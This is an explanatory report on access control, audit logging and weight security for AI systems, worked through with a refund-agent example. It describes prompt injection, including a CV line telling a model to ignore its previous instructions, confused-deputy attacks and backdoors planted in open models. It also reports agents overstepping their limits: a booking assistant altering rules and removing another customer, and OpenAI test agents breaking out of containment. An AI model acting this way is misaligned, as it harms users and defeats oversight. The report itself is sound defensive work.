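# Access control and audit trails for AI systems: who may do what, what logs must record, and how much transparency is enough

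## What has to be guarded, and from whom

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which data, machines and functions. An audit trail is a set of records complete enough for an investigator to reconstruct who did what, when and by whose authority. Both are much older than today's artificial intelligence (AI), but companies that build or use AI now need them for two reasons. First, an AI model costs a great deal to make and very little to copy, since it is essentially a file of numbers. Second, many models now work as AI agents, which means they are connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, and can take actions as well as answer questions. Agents often use real passwords and keys inside a company's systems.

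### From a request to a record

When an employee tries to open the payroll file, the system first identifies the principal, meaning the person, program or AI agent making the request, from the user name the employee types. It then authenticates the principal, which means checking that the name is genuine, using a credential. A credential is a password, key or token that proves who a principal is or what it may do. The system then decides whether to authorize the request by comparing it with its rules, which might let this employee read the file but not change a salary. Finally, it writes the event to a log, a stored series of event records.

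Much of this vocabulary was in use by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a principal as the thing that receives authorizations and "thus the unit of accountability". If six administrators share one password, the log shows that the shared account deleted a file, but nobody can tell which of the six did it. Similarly, if an AI agent runs under an employee's login, the log doesn't show whether the agent or the employee acted. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, groups its questions about AI agents under nearly the same headings: identification, authentication, authorization and auditing.

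A system can keep its access rules with the object being protected or with the principal seeking access. An access control list is kept with the object and lists who may use it. A capability is held by the principal and works like a ticket that nobody can forge, giving access to whoever presents it. The choice between them determines whether one of the oldest tricks against privileged programs works.

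### Four rules for granting access

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still teaching in a university security course four decades later. The best known is least privilege, which gives each principal only the access its present task needs. For example, a hotel cleaner's key card might open one floor for one shift. Similarly, the UK Cabinet Office tells staff to use a read-only role by default in cloud accounts, and an administrator role only for a specific task, in a session that expires in under twelve hours. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also saw a benefit for audit, since investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object,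 so Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval.

Segregation of duties means that no single principal can both propose and approve a sensitive action. In an accounts office, one clerk enters the invoice and a colleague releases the payment. David Clark and David Wilson put this rule at the centre of commercial security in 1987. *Commercial Security* summarises their argument that most businesses care more about whether their records are true than about whether they stay secret. A stock database, for example, can be checked against a count of the goods in the warehouse. Splitting the work helps keep such records true, because a false entry then takes two dishonest people, or one dishonest person and one careless one.

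Under zero trust, the system checks every request on its own merits, wherever in the network it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST document that most later guidance builds on, compares older company networks to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then move freely around the departure area. An intruder who got past the perimeter of such a network could move from machine to machine. Zero trust assumes that the intruder is already inside and moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. The document's definition refers to decisions for each request, but one of its tenets is looser. It grants access for each session and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference matters more for an agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, than for a person who opens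 three files in a morning.

The last rule concerns privileged access, which is access that can change a system, its safeguards or its records, or copy its most valuable assets. Privileged-access management covers the rules and tools for granting, time-limiting, supervising and withdrawing it. One example of privileged access is the emergency account an organization keeps for when normal logins fail. GCSB's *Privileged Access Management*, part of New Zealand's government security manual, suggests splitting that account's password in two and locking the halves in separate safes. It also warns that an organization can have two or three times as many privileged accounts as employees, some of them forgotten. Forgotten accounts are the extreme case of standing access, which is permission that stays in force when no task needs it.

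### The assets of an AI pipeline

In the order in which a company produces or acquires them, the things to guard are these.

| Asset | Harm if someone reads or copies it | Harm if someone changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the text, images and records a model learns from | Personal or confidential material leaks | Poisoned examples degrade or bias the model's later decisions |
| Training code: the programs that prepare the data and run the training | A competitor learns the method | Every model trained afterwards inherits the alteration |
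| Model weights: the numbers learned in training | Whoever copies them has the model, and can run it without the owner's safeguards | The model behaves differently for all its users |
| System prompts: the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user speaks | An attacker learns the rules and can look for gaps in them | The agent works to somebody else's rules |
| Tools and their credentials | A thief can act under the agent's name | The agent gains powers that nobody approved |
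| Logs | Customers' data and internal prompts leak, sometimes with keys among them | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |

These losses differ in how far the owner can repair them. An administrator can cancel a stolen key or restore a system prompt in minutes, but no one can recall copied weights. Tampering with training data or code falls between these extremes. The owner can retrain the model, which is expensive, but first has to notice the tampering, and the only symptom may be odd behaviour in a finished model months later.

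Official policy has begun to reflect this, though unevenly. The *Privileged Users Security policy* of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, updated in June 2026, counts as privileged any identity that can modify AI training data, model weights or the inference pipeline, which is the software that runs a finished model. This covers changing the weights but not copying them. That may be reasonable for a department that mostly uses other people's models, but for a company whose weights are its main property, read access is a greater danger than write access.

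The obvious threats are outsiders with stolen credentials and insiders with a grudge. AI agents make both harder to guard against. The fullest official treatment is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security agency wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It notes that attackers can steal an agent's keys when an organization never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them badly. In one of its hypothetical cases, an agent installs software patches and can write anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, using its own permissions to delete logs that the employee has no right to delete.

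### A support agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent on its support desk. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the order, judges whether the complaint fits the shop's refund rules, and refunds up to 200 euros. It passes anything larger to staff. The customer is the user. The owner is the head of customer support, who chose to deploy the agent and is responsible for what it does. The agent has two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. Its credentials are a token for the order database and a key for the payment service. Its system prompt contains the refund rules.

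Suppose too that the shop set this up in the quickest way. The database token then gives access to every customer's orders, because the agent serves every customer. The payment key allows refunds of any size, so the 200-euro limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt.

The Australian-led guidance describes a hypothetical company in much the same position. Its agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier, skips a thorough review of its privileges and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it obtained earlier, so the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack does not depend on how a language model works. Saltzer and Schroeder's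 1975 warning about remembered permissions covers the central flaw, and the guidance advises organizations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks.

### What is new when the principal is a model

Some of the trouble, however, does come from the model. A payroll file is only an asset to guard, but a model with tools is also a principal whose requests need checking. Someone who alters the refund agent's weights or system prompt does not need to steal the payment key, because the agent already holds it.

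A program with authority of its own can also end up using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* named this problem and illustrated it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code for the machine, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

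The operating system had applied its rules correctly, and nobody had stolen a password. Hardy concluded that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have worked, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy proposed using capabilities instead. The user gives the compiler a capability that both names the output file and permits writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such capability to give.

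The refund agent is open to the same trick. A customer who is allowed to see only their own orders quotes a stranger's order number, and the agent looks it up because its token opens every order. Hardy's remedy works well here too. If the shop's software gives the agent a ticket that opens only the signed-in customer's orders, the agent can't open the stranger's order, whatever the customer writes.

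A language model is easier to confuse than a compiler. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw. A designer should assume that an attacker who can get text in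 front of the model can use its tools directly.

The designer can't simply stop the model from taking instructions from what it reads. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has to do this when it learns a new tool from the tool's documentation. Useful guidance differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about the text's origin.

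David C finds it attractive to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the shop's refund agent from issuing a refund after reading a customer's message, because customers cannot issue refunds themselves. The shop must then either move the decision to pay outside the model or accept some losses to fraud. The 200-euro limit, even when enforced, caps the size of each loss but not the number of losses.

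The remaining difficulty is that nobody can list an agent's next steps in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare them with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a programmer asking an agent to comment on item 745 in GitLab, a site where teams track their work. For that request, the agent needs to open one page and write in one box. When the programmer then asks for a summary of the item, the right permissions change, and by then the agent may have read hostile text that could influence any attempt to work out the new ones. Using a second model to check the first helps less than it seems to. If the second model blocks improper requests 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can keep trying to find the 1 per cent it misses.

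This kind of harm does not require an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so it could reserve places earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

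In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other questions, how to apply least privilege to a principal like this, but did not propose an answer. The problem is less difficult for some agents than for others. The refund agent has two tools, so its owner can list everything it is able to do, though not the order in which it will do it. The owner of an office assistant with a browser and a mailbox cannot make such a list.

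## Limiting staff access to weights, prompts and training systems

Access rules for staff are older and better tested than those for AI agents, because a company can describe an employee's job in advance but often cannot do the same for an agent's next steps. Companies still neglect the rules for staff. Reuters reported in November 2026 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, carried in The Indian Express) that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

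### Access for one task at a time

Limiting access starts with ranking assets by the harm their loss would do, with the weights of a company's strongest model at the top and the prompt of a minor internal tool near the bottom. Ranking is easier when there are few copies to find. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organization RAND, advises companies to store weights on secure servers and never on local devices, to encrypt them in storage and in transit, and to restrict access by role.

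The company then lists every person and program that can reach each asset, including through indirect routes, which are harder to identify. An engineer with no permission to read the weights may still administer the backups or the machine that holds the weights. OpenAI now uses AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

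Once the list exists, the company removes standing access and makes people request access when they need it. *Privileged User Management* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), a draft design for systems that work this way, gives the sequence as request, approve, checkout, session, record and rotate. Suppose a training run keeps crashing and an engineer needs to inspect a saved copy of the weights. The engineer submits a request that gives the file, the reason and a two-hour window, and a colleague responsible for the weights approves it. The access system then opens a session through a relay, which records each command and keeps the engineer from seeing the password. When the two hours are up, the system changes the password, so any copy of the old one stops working.

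Some actions need a second person's approval as well as a reason. These include copying weights out of their store, changing who may read them, switching off logging, and replacing the system prompt of a public product. Under dual authorization, the system refuses to carry out such an action until two authorized people have approved it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests enforcing this with split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a cryptographic key and neither part works alone. This is much stronger than a written policy, which an administrator with full permissions can ignore.

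A two-person rule can delay an urgent fix if a system misbehaves at night while the second person is asleep. In its commentary on dual authorization, which the SL5 standard reprints, NIST tells organizations to consider this risk where public safety needs an immediate response. The usual solution is an emergency account, like the one with the split password in New Zealand's manual. Using it should immediately alert the security team and start a recording. Afterwards, someone reviews what happened and changes the password. The alert has to go to people who cannot use the account, or an intruder who gets in through it could silence the alert.

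### Dividing the work along the pipeline

Segregation of duties extends the principle of dual authorization from single acts to the whole process of turning a researcher's idea into a released model. One workable division is as follows.

| Step | Who does it | What the system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Write training code | A researcher | The author approving their own change |
| Approve the code | A second engineer who knows that part of the code | Approval from someone who helped write it |
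| Start the run | Training operations staff | Code that nobody has approved |
| Sign the finished model | A small release-security group, once the test results are in | A signature from anyone who trained the model |
| Release it | The product's owner | A model without a valid signature |

NIST's rule on changes, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, requires two people qualified to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organization approved. It also suggests rotating the duty among staff, because a permanent pair has more opportunity to collude. A company with only three people who understand its training code will find it hard to do both.

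The people who run access control should not also run the audit function, according to the NIST text in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*. Otherwise, one administrator could grant themselves access to the weights, copy them and delete the records of both actions.

System prompts belong in this scheme too, although they are short texts and easy to treat less strictly than code. Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, resulted from treating them that way. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok told the model to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change believing it would help, without asking anyone to confirm it. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. A mandatory second approval would have stopped the change unless the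 reviewer had agreed with it.

The May incident is more instructive, because by then xAI had a review process for prompts. At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The account began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI admitted the next day that the change had bypassed its existing code review. The company promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the prompts, which lets outsiders spot a bad line once it is live.

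The change in May would not have gone through if the production system had loaded only prompts signed by both author and reviewer, and if no employee had held standing permission to edit the live prompt. A second approval that the system didn't enforce would not have helped, since somebody bypassed the existing review. The online shop from the previous section needs the same controls on a smaller scale. Until it moves the refund limit out of the prompt, anyone who can edit the prompt can raise the limit from 200 euros to 2,000.

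### Jobs that run without a person

People start the pipeline, but programs do most of the work in it. One job cleans the training data, another trains the model, and others test it and load it into the service that customers use. If a company gives all these jobs one shared account to save time, an intruder who takes over the data-cleaning job, which handles files from the open internet, can also read the weights. If each job has its own account, the company can limit the data-cleaning job to reading raw files and writing cleaned data, and can let the testing job read a saved model without being able to change it.

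Each job also has to check the file it receives from the previous one, and can use a cryptographic signature to do so. The signing program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. The next job recomputes the fingerprint and verifies the signature. If even one of the billions of weights has changed, the check fails. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend this check for downloaded models in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), and argue that no amount of testing a model's behaviour can establish which file it is.

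Two experiments in the same article support them. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. Ordinary tests could easily miss either change, but a signature check would catch both if the tampering happened after signing. It would not catch a backdoor added during training, because the signing group would be signing an already compromised model. To catch that kind of backdoor, the company depends on the earlier steps, where a second engineer reads the code.

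Zero trust also means that a job isn't trusted just because it runs inside the company's own network. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, applies this principle strictly. The weights stay encrypted, and a job that needs them requests a one-time challenge from a key broker. The processor running the job returns a signed statement that includes the challenge and a measurement of the software it has loaded. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and haven't been revoked, and only then releases a decryption key that works for that job alone. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) also reports that the broker can't distinguish a forged statement from a real one if an attacker has physically extracted the signing key from a chip. Researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this type.

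### RAND's five levels

How far a company should take these restrictions depends on who it expects will try to steal from it. The most widely used scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts in security, AI and government. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. The measures below are a small selection, and each level also includes the measures from lower levels.

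| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures on access and records |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, multifactor login, an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, logging of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software interfaces that make copying hard |
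| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output rate built into hardware, hardware protection for the logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. RAND says insiders are among the biggest risks to an SL2 system, which is not designed to stop them, so a company's announcement that it meets SL2 says very little about the danger from its own staff. SL5 rules out any alternative way to recover a lost encryption key. A thief could use such a method too, and a company at that level accepts the risk of locking itself out.

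The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them is cut to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. A few doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements about what should work, which RAND did not test against real attackers. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

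RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, makes SL3 more practical by setting out 262 controls against 31 routes of attack. A company could put these controls in place in stages over six to twelve months. For a firm worried mainly about criminals and its own employees, this report is the most useful of these documents.

The SL5 standard, a first draft from a non-profit task force, covers the top security level. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. They would therefore keep the weights in "enclaves", each in a single building and inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively.

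Staff fall into five sensitivity tiers. Only the top tier, the weight custodians, may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Any dual authorization for an operation on the weights must include at least one custodian. The company logs everything that escorted visitors do. It repeats background checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

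The draft adds less on auditing. It requires continuous checks that the AI chips are running authorized code, with tamper-evident logs of the results. It has no chapter on ordinary audit records because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to existing government baselines. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge two larger gaps. A private company may be unable to vet its staff well enough to exclude a foreign agent, and might need a government's help. Today's chips also have no protection against an attacker who leaks the weights by combining operations that are each permitted.

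### Slowing a theft down

Most of these controls are meant to keep unauthorized people from reaching the weights. A limit on outgoing data is meant for cases where someone has already reached them, and it makes theft harder because a large model's weights take up so much space.

The time needed to steal model weights over a network is the file size divided by the connection speed. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, copying it takes about 22 hours, so a thief who starts on Friday evening can finish before staff return on Monday. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice the theft.

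Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time needed to steal them from 93 days to 23. Four exits from the enclave, each with its own 1-megabit cap, would also cut the time to a quarter, so the cap has to apply to their combined traffic. It also has to be enforced in hardware, so that an intruder with an administrator's password cannot raise it. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a cap as a backstop for when monitoring fails.

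Limits on how much data can leave the enclave also restrict legitimate work. One megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 English words a second, which is ample for a research group but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users. This partly explains why the people RAND interviewed disagreed so sharply. Some called output limits an incredibly useful tool with little effect on legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Both could be right about different systems. The SL5 draft suggests ways to send less data, such as removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending only the summary of an experiment. Staff would carry anything larger between buildings on encrypted disks. That could rule out training one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an unsolved problem.

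### Why knowledge is harder to lock up than a file

Limiting outgoing data does not protect research ideas. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-kilobyte note describing a new training method takes less than a second to send, and the person who wrote it can share the idea from memory.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who steals two years of methods could reach the same performance with roughly an eighth of the computing power.

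While weights can sit on a few guarded servers, insights are spread across code, documents, chat channels and researchers' memories, and some can be inferred from a stolen model. A company can close a departing researcher's account, but the researcher will still remember the insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for insights to leak. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or listening to a careless conversation, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

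Their main remedy is compartmentalization, dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The first two of their five levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, an insider-threat detection programme and a divided network. The top two add shielded rooms, vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. At those levels, they expect the restrictions to interfere with productive work more than restrictions on weights do, because they affect conversations and documents that researchers use all day.

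On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing says he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The Indian Express reports that the size and complexity of the shared code repository may once have deterred thieves, but that AI agents can now search that much material. A company that gives its staff an AI search tool should therefore make the tool check the permissions of whoever is asking. Otherwise it becomes another confused deputy, using its own access to retrieve documents that the person isn't allowed to see.

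### What the leading labs say they do

Anthropic has been the most specific about these two controls. When it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights and said it had set preliminary limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold them, though it gave no figure. Google DeepMind's safety framework from the same year uses RAND's levels to set its security targets but gives little detail about how the company controls access.

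In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out into its research infrastructure and then into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is mainly about containing the company's own models. It says that OpenAI now believes the responsible course is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Network barriers cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through them. OpenAI presents these barriers as protection against models, but they should also make it harder for an employee to upload weights directly.

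These are all companies' descriptions of themselves, and outsiders have found gaps. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. Neither company has reported losing weights in these incidents, but their chat channels and code contain technical insights.

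### Slower research and tired approvers

Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, who left in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a tight race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Security does slow research. A researcher in an SL5 enclave cannot try a quick idea on the weights, because every change must first be tested and signed. Security also takes people away from other work. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

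Requiring more approvals also makes reviewers less careful. Someone who has approved two hundred legitimate requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, and a second signature from someone who hasn't read the request adds delay without improving safety.

Reducing the number of requests that need a person's approval helps more. RAND notes that tighter software interfaces ease the conflict over how many staff may reach the weights. For example, a tool might run a researcher's experiment on the model and return only the measurements, with no command for copying the weights. Dozens of people could then use the tool without asking each time, and the company could reserve its two-person rule for the few actions that would release the weights. The company can also occasionally submit an improper request to see whether anyone refuses it, much like the staff integrity tests that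 RAND lists at SL4. These remedies work when dozens of people are making requests, but an AI agent can send an approver hundreds of requests in an hour.

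## Giving AI agents their own identities and narrow permissions

An agent can send approval requests faster than anyone can read them, so a company has to set most of the agent's limits before the agent starts work. The company has to choose the agent's account first, because the account determines what the agent can reach and whose name appears in the log.

### Three ways to sign in

The quickest way to connect an agent is through a shared service account, which is used by programs rather than a person. Suppose the online shop already has one for its warehouse software and its nightly sales report. If the refund agent gets that account's key, it can reach whatever those programs need, and the log records only the shared account. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that such a key doesn't prove identity, since any person or program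 that obtains it can use it. They add that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Coding and office assistants often run under the login of the employee who starts them, so they can open everything the employee can. That may include privileges the employee has collected over years in different jobs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. The log names only the employee, so it can't be used to prove whether the employee or the assistant deleted a missing folder.

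Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it. The agent then works with delegated authority, meaning authority that another principal has passed to it.

| Sign-in | What the agent can reach | Whom the log names | What else stops if the company cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The shared account | Every other program using the key |
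| The user's own credentials | Everything the user may do | The user | The user's own work |
| Its own identity with delegated authority | What the delegation covers, within the agent's own limits | The agent and the person it acted for | Nothing |

When a company delegates work to an agent, it must decide whose authority the agent is using for each action. When the refund agent looks up the lamp order, it acts for the customer, who has a right to see that order. When it pays the refund, it acts for the head of customer support, because customers have no right to pay themselves. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because it could not keep two such authorities separate. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request. The shop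 should give its agent one token for reading the order and another for paying the refund.

### Issuing, passing on and cancelling a token

Companies usually delegate access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token from an authorization server, the software that controls who gets access to what.

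Before the server issues a token, the agent must prove which program it is. A stored password could leak like any other key, so many companies use workload identity instead. The platform checks which software is running and where, then gives the running program, or workload, a short-lived cryptographic identity. SPIFFE, one of the standards that Booth and colleagues listed in NIST's concept paper, is a framework for issuing these identities.

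When the customer signs in and reports the broken lamp, the agent sends the authorization server its workload identity and proof of the customer's session. The server checks both against its rules and signs a token with contents like these.

| Field | Token for reading the lamp order |
|---|---|
| User | Customer 3107 |
| Agent | The refund agent |
| Task | Support conversation 5520 |
| Resources | Order 8841 in the order database, read only |
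| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |

Many OAuth tokens carry only broad permissions, such as "read orders". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an agent request permission to read a single order.

The agent sends the token with each request. The database checks the token's signature and expiry time, and makes sure the request is for order 8841. An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a private key that the agent keeps and uses to sign its requests, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

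Suppose the customer attaches a photo, and the refund agent asks a photo agent to judge the damage. If the refund agent forwards its own token, the photo agent can read the whole order, and the log records the refund agent as the reader. Token exchange, also part of the OAuth family, avoids both problems. The refund agent presents its token to the authorization server and requests a narrower one for the photo agent. The new token still names the customer, but it identifies the photo agent as the one acting and records that the refund agent delegated the work. It might allow the photo agent to read only the product description and expire after two minutes.

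The token exchange standard lets a new token carry less access than the original but doesn't require it, so the shop has to add a rule that refuses any exchange for more access than the original token gave. An opinion piece from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a stricter design in which every hand-off carries a signed record of who authorized whom, when and for what. The database can then check the whole chain without contacting the server.

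The simplest way to end a token is to let it expire. Cancelling one early is harder because the database can check the signature without contacting the server, so it accepts a cancelled token until the token expires. An agent making two calls a second could make 1,200 in ten minutes. The shop can make the database check with the server every time, but this slows each request and halts all work if the server fails. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, add that cancellation takes time to spread and that requests already under way still finish.

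The shop also has to cancel any tokens that were issued through an exchange, including the photo agent's, and stop the agent's running session. Help Net Security reports that some organizations can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end the session.

An OAuth token can still grant broad access. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce, and took data from more than 700 organizations. Kovalsky, who works for a security vendor, writes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that the tokens carried the same broad access Drift used for its own work, and that people rarely reviewed this access. Tokens limited to one record and ten minutes would have been far less useful to the attackers.

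### NIST's work on agent identity

Most of these standards predate AI agents, and NIST is trying to determine how far they apply to them. The February 2026 concept paper proposed a laboratory project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. It excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, which are harder to handle because the company doesn't control how they identify themselves. Besides least privilege, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and whether its identity should be permanent or last only for a task.

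The paper drew more than 600 responses. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) asked for a unique identifier for every agent. Companies including Okta and Twilio made similar requests in reply to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Respondents to that inquiry broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but are incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity products, so their support for agent identities is weak evidence on its own. A better argument for agent identities is that logs need to name the agent.

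Fisher and Galluzzo's August post for NIST drew on the responses to describe bad habits that companies were repeating with agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record its actions where the agent can't alter the record. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

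NIST has not yet published its detailed practice guide with working examples from its laboratory, so companies can follow its principles but have no NIST design to copy. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE's project page, lists even the project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

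### Five places to narrow an agent's access

A token for order 8841 doesn't specify how often the agent may read the order, which parts the agent sees, or what it may pass on. A company can narrow an agent's access at five levels: the tools it can see, the calls it can make, the arguments it can put in those calls, the data that comes back, and the authority it can pass to others. An argument is a value the agent fills in, such as the amount of a refund. The refund agent might have these settings.

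| Level | Setting for the refund agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Order lookup and refund only | Changing a customer's address or password |
| Tool calls | One refund per order, after a lookup of that order; 3,000 euros a day across all customers | Draining the shop's account through many small refunds |
| Arguments | The order belongs to the signed-in customer; the refund is at most 200 euros, and no more than the customer paid; the money returns to the original card | Opening a stranger's order, or paying a stranger |
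| Data returned | Item, price, delivery date and refund status | Leaking home addresses, card details or staff notes |
| Authority passed on | Two minutes' access to the product description, with no right to pay or to delegate further | A second agent issuing refunds |

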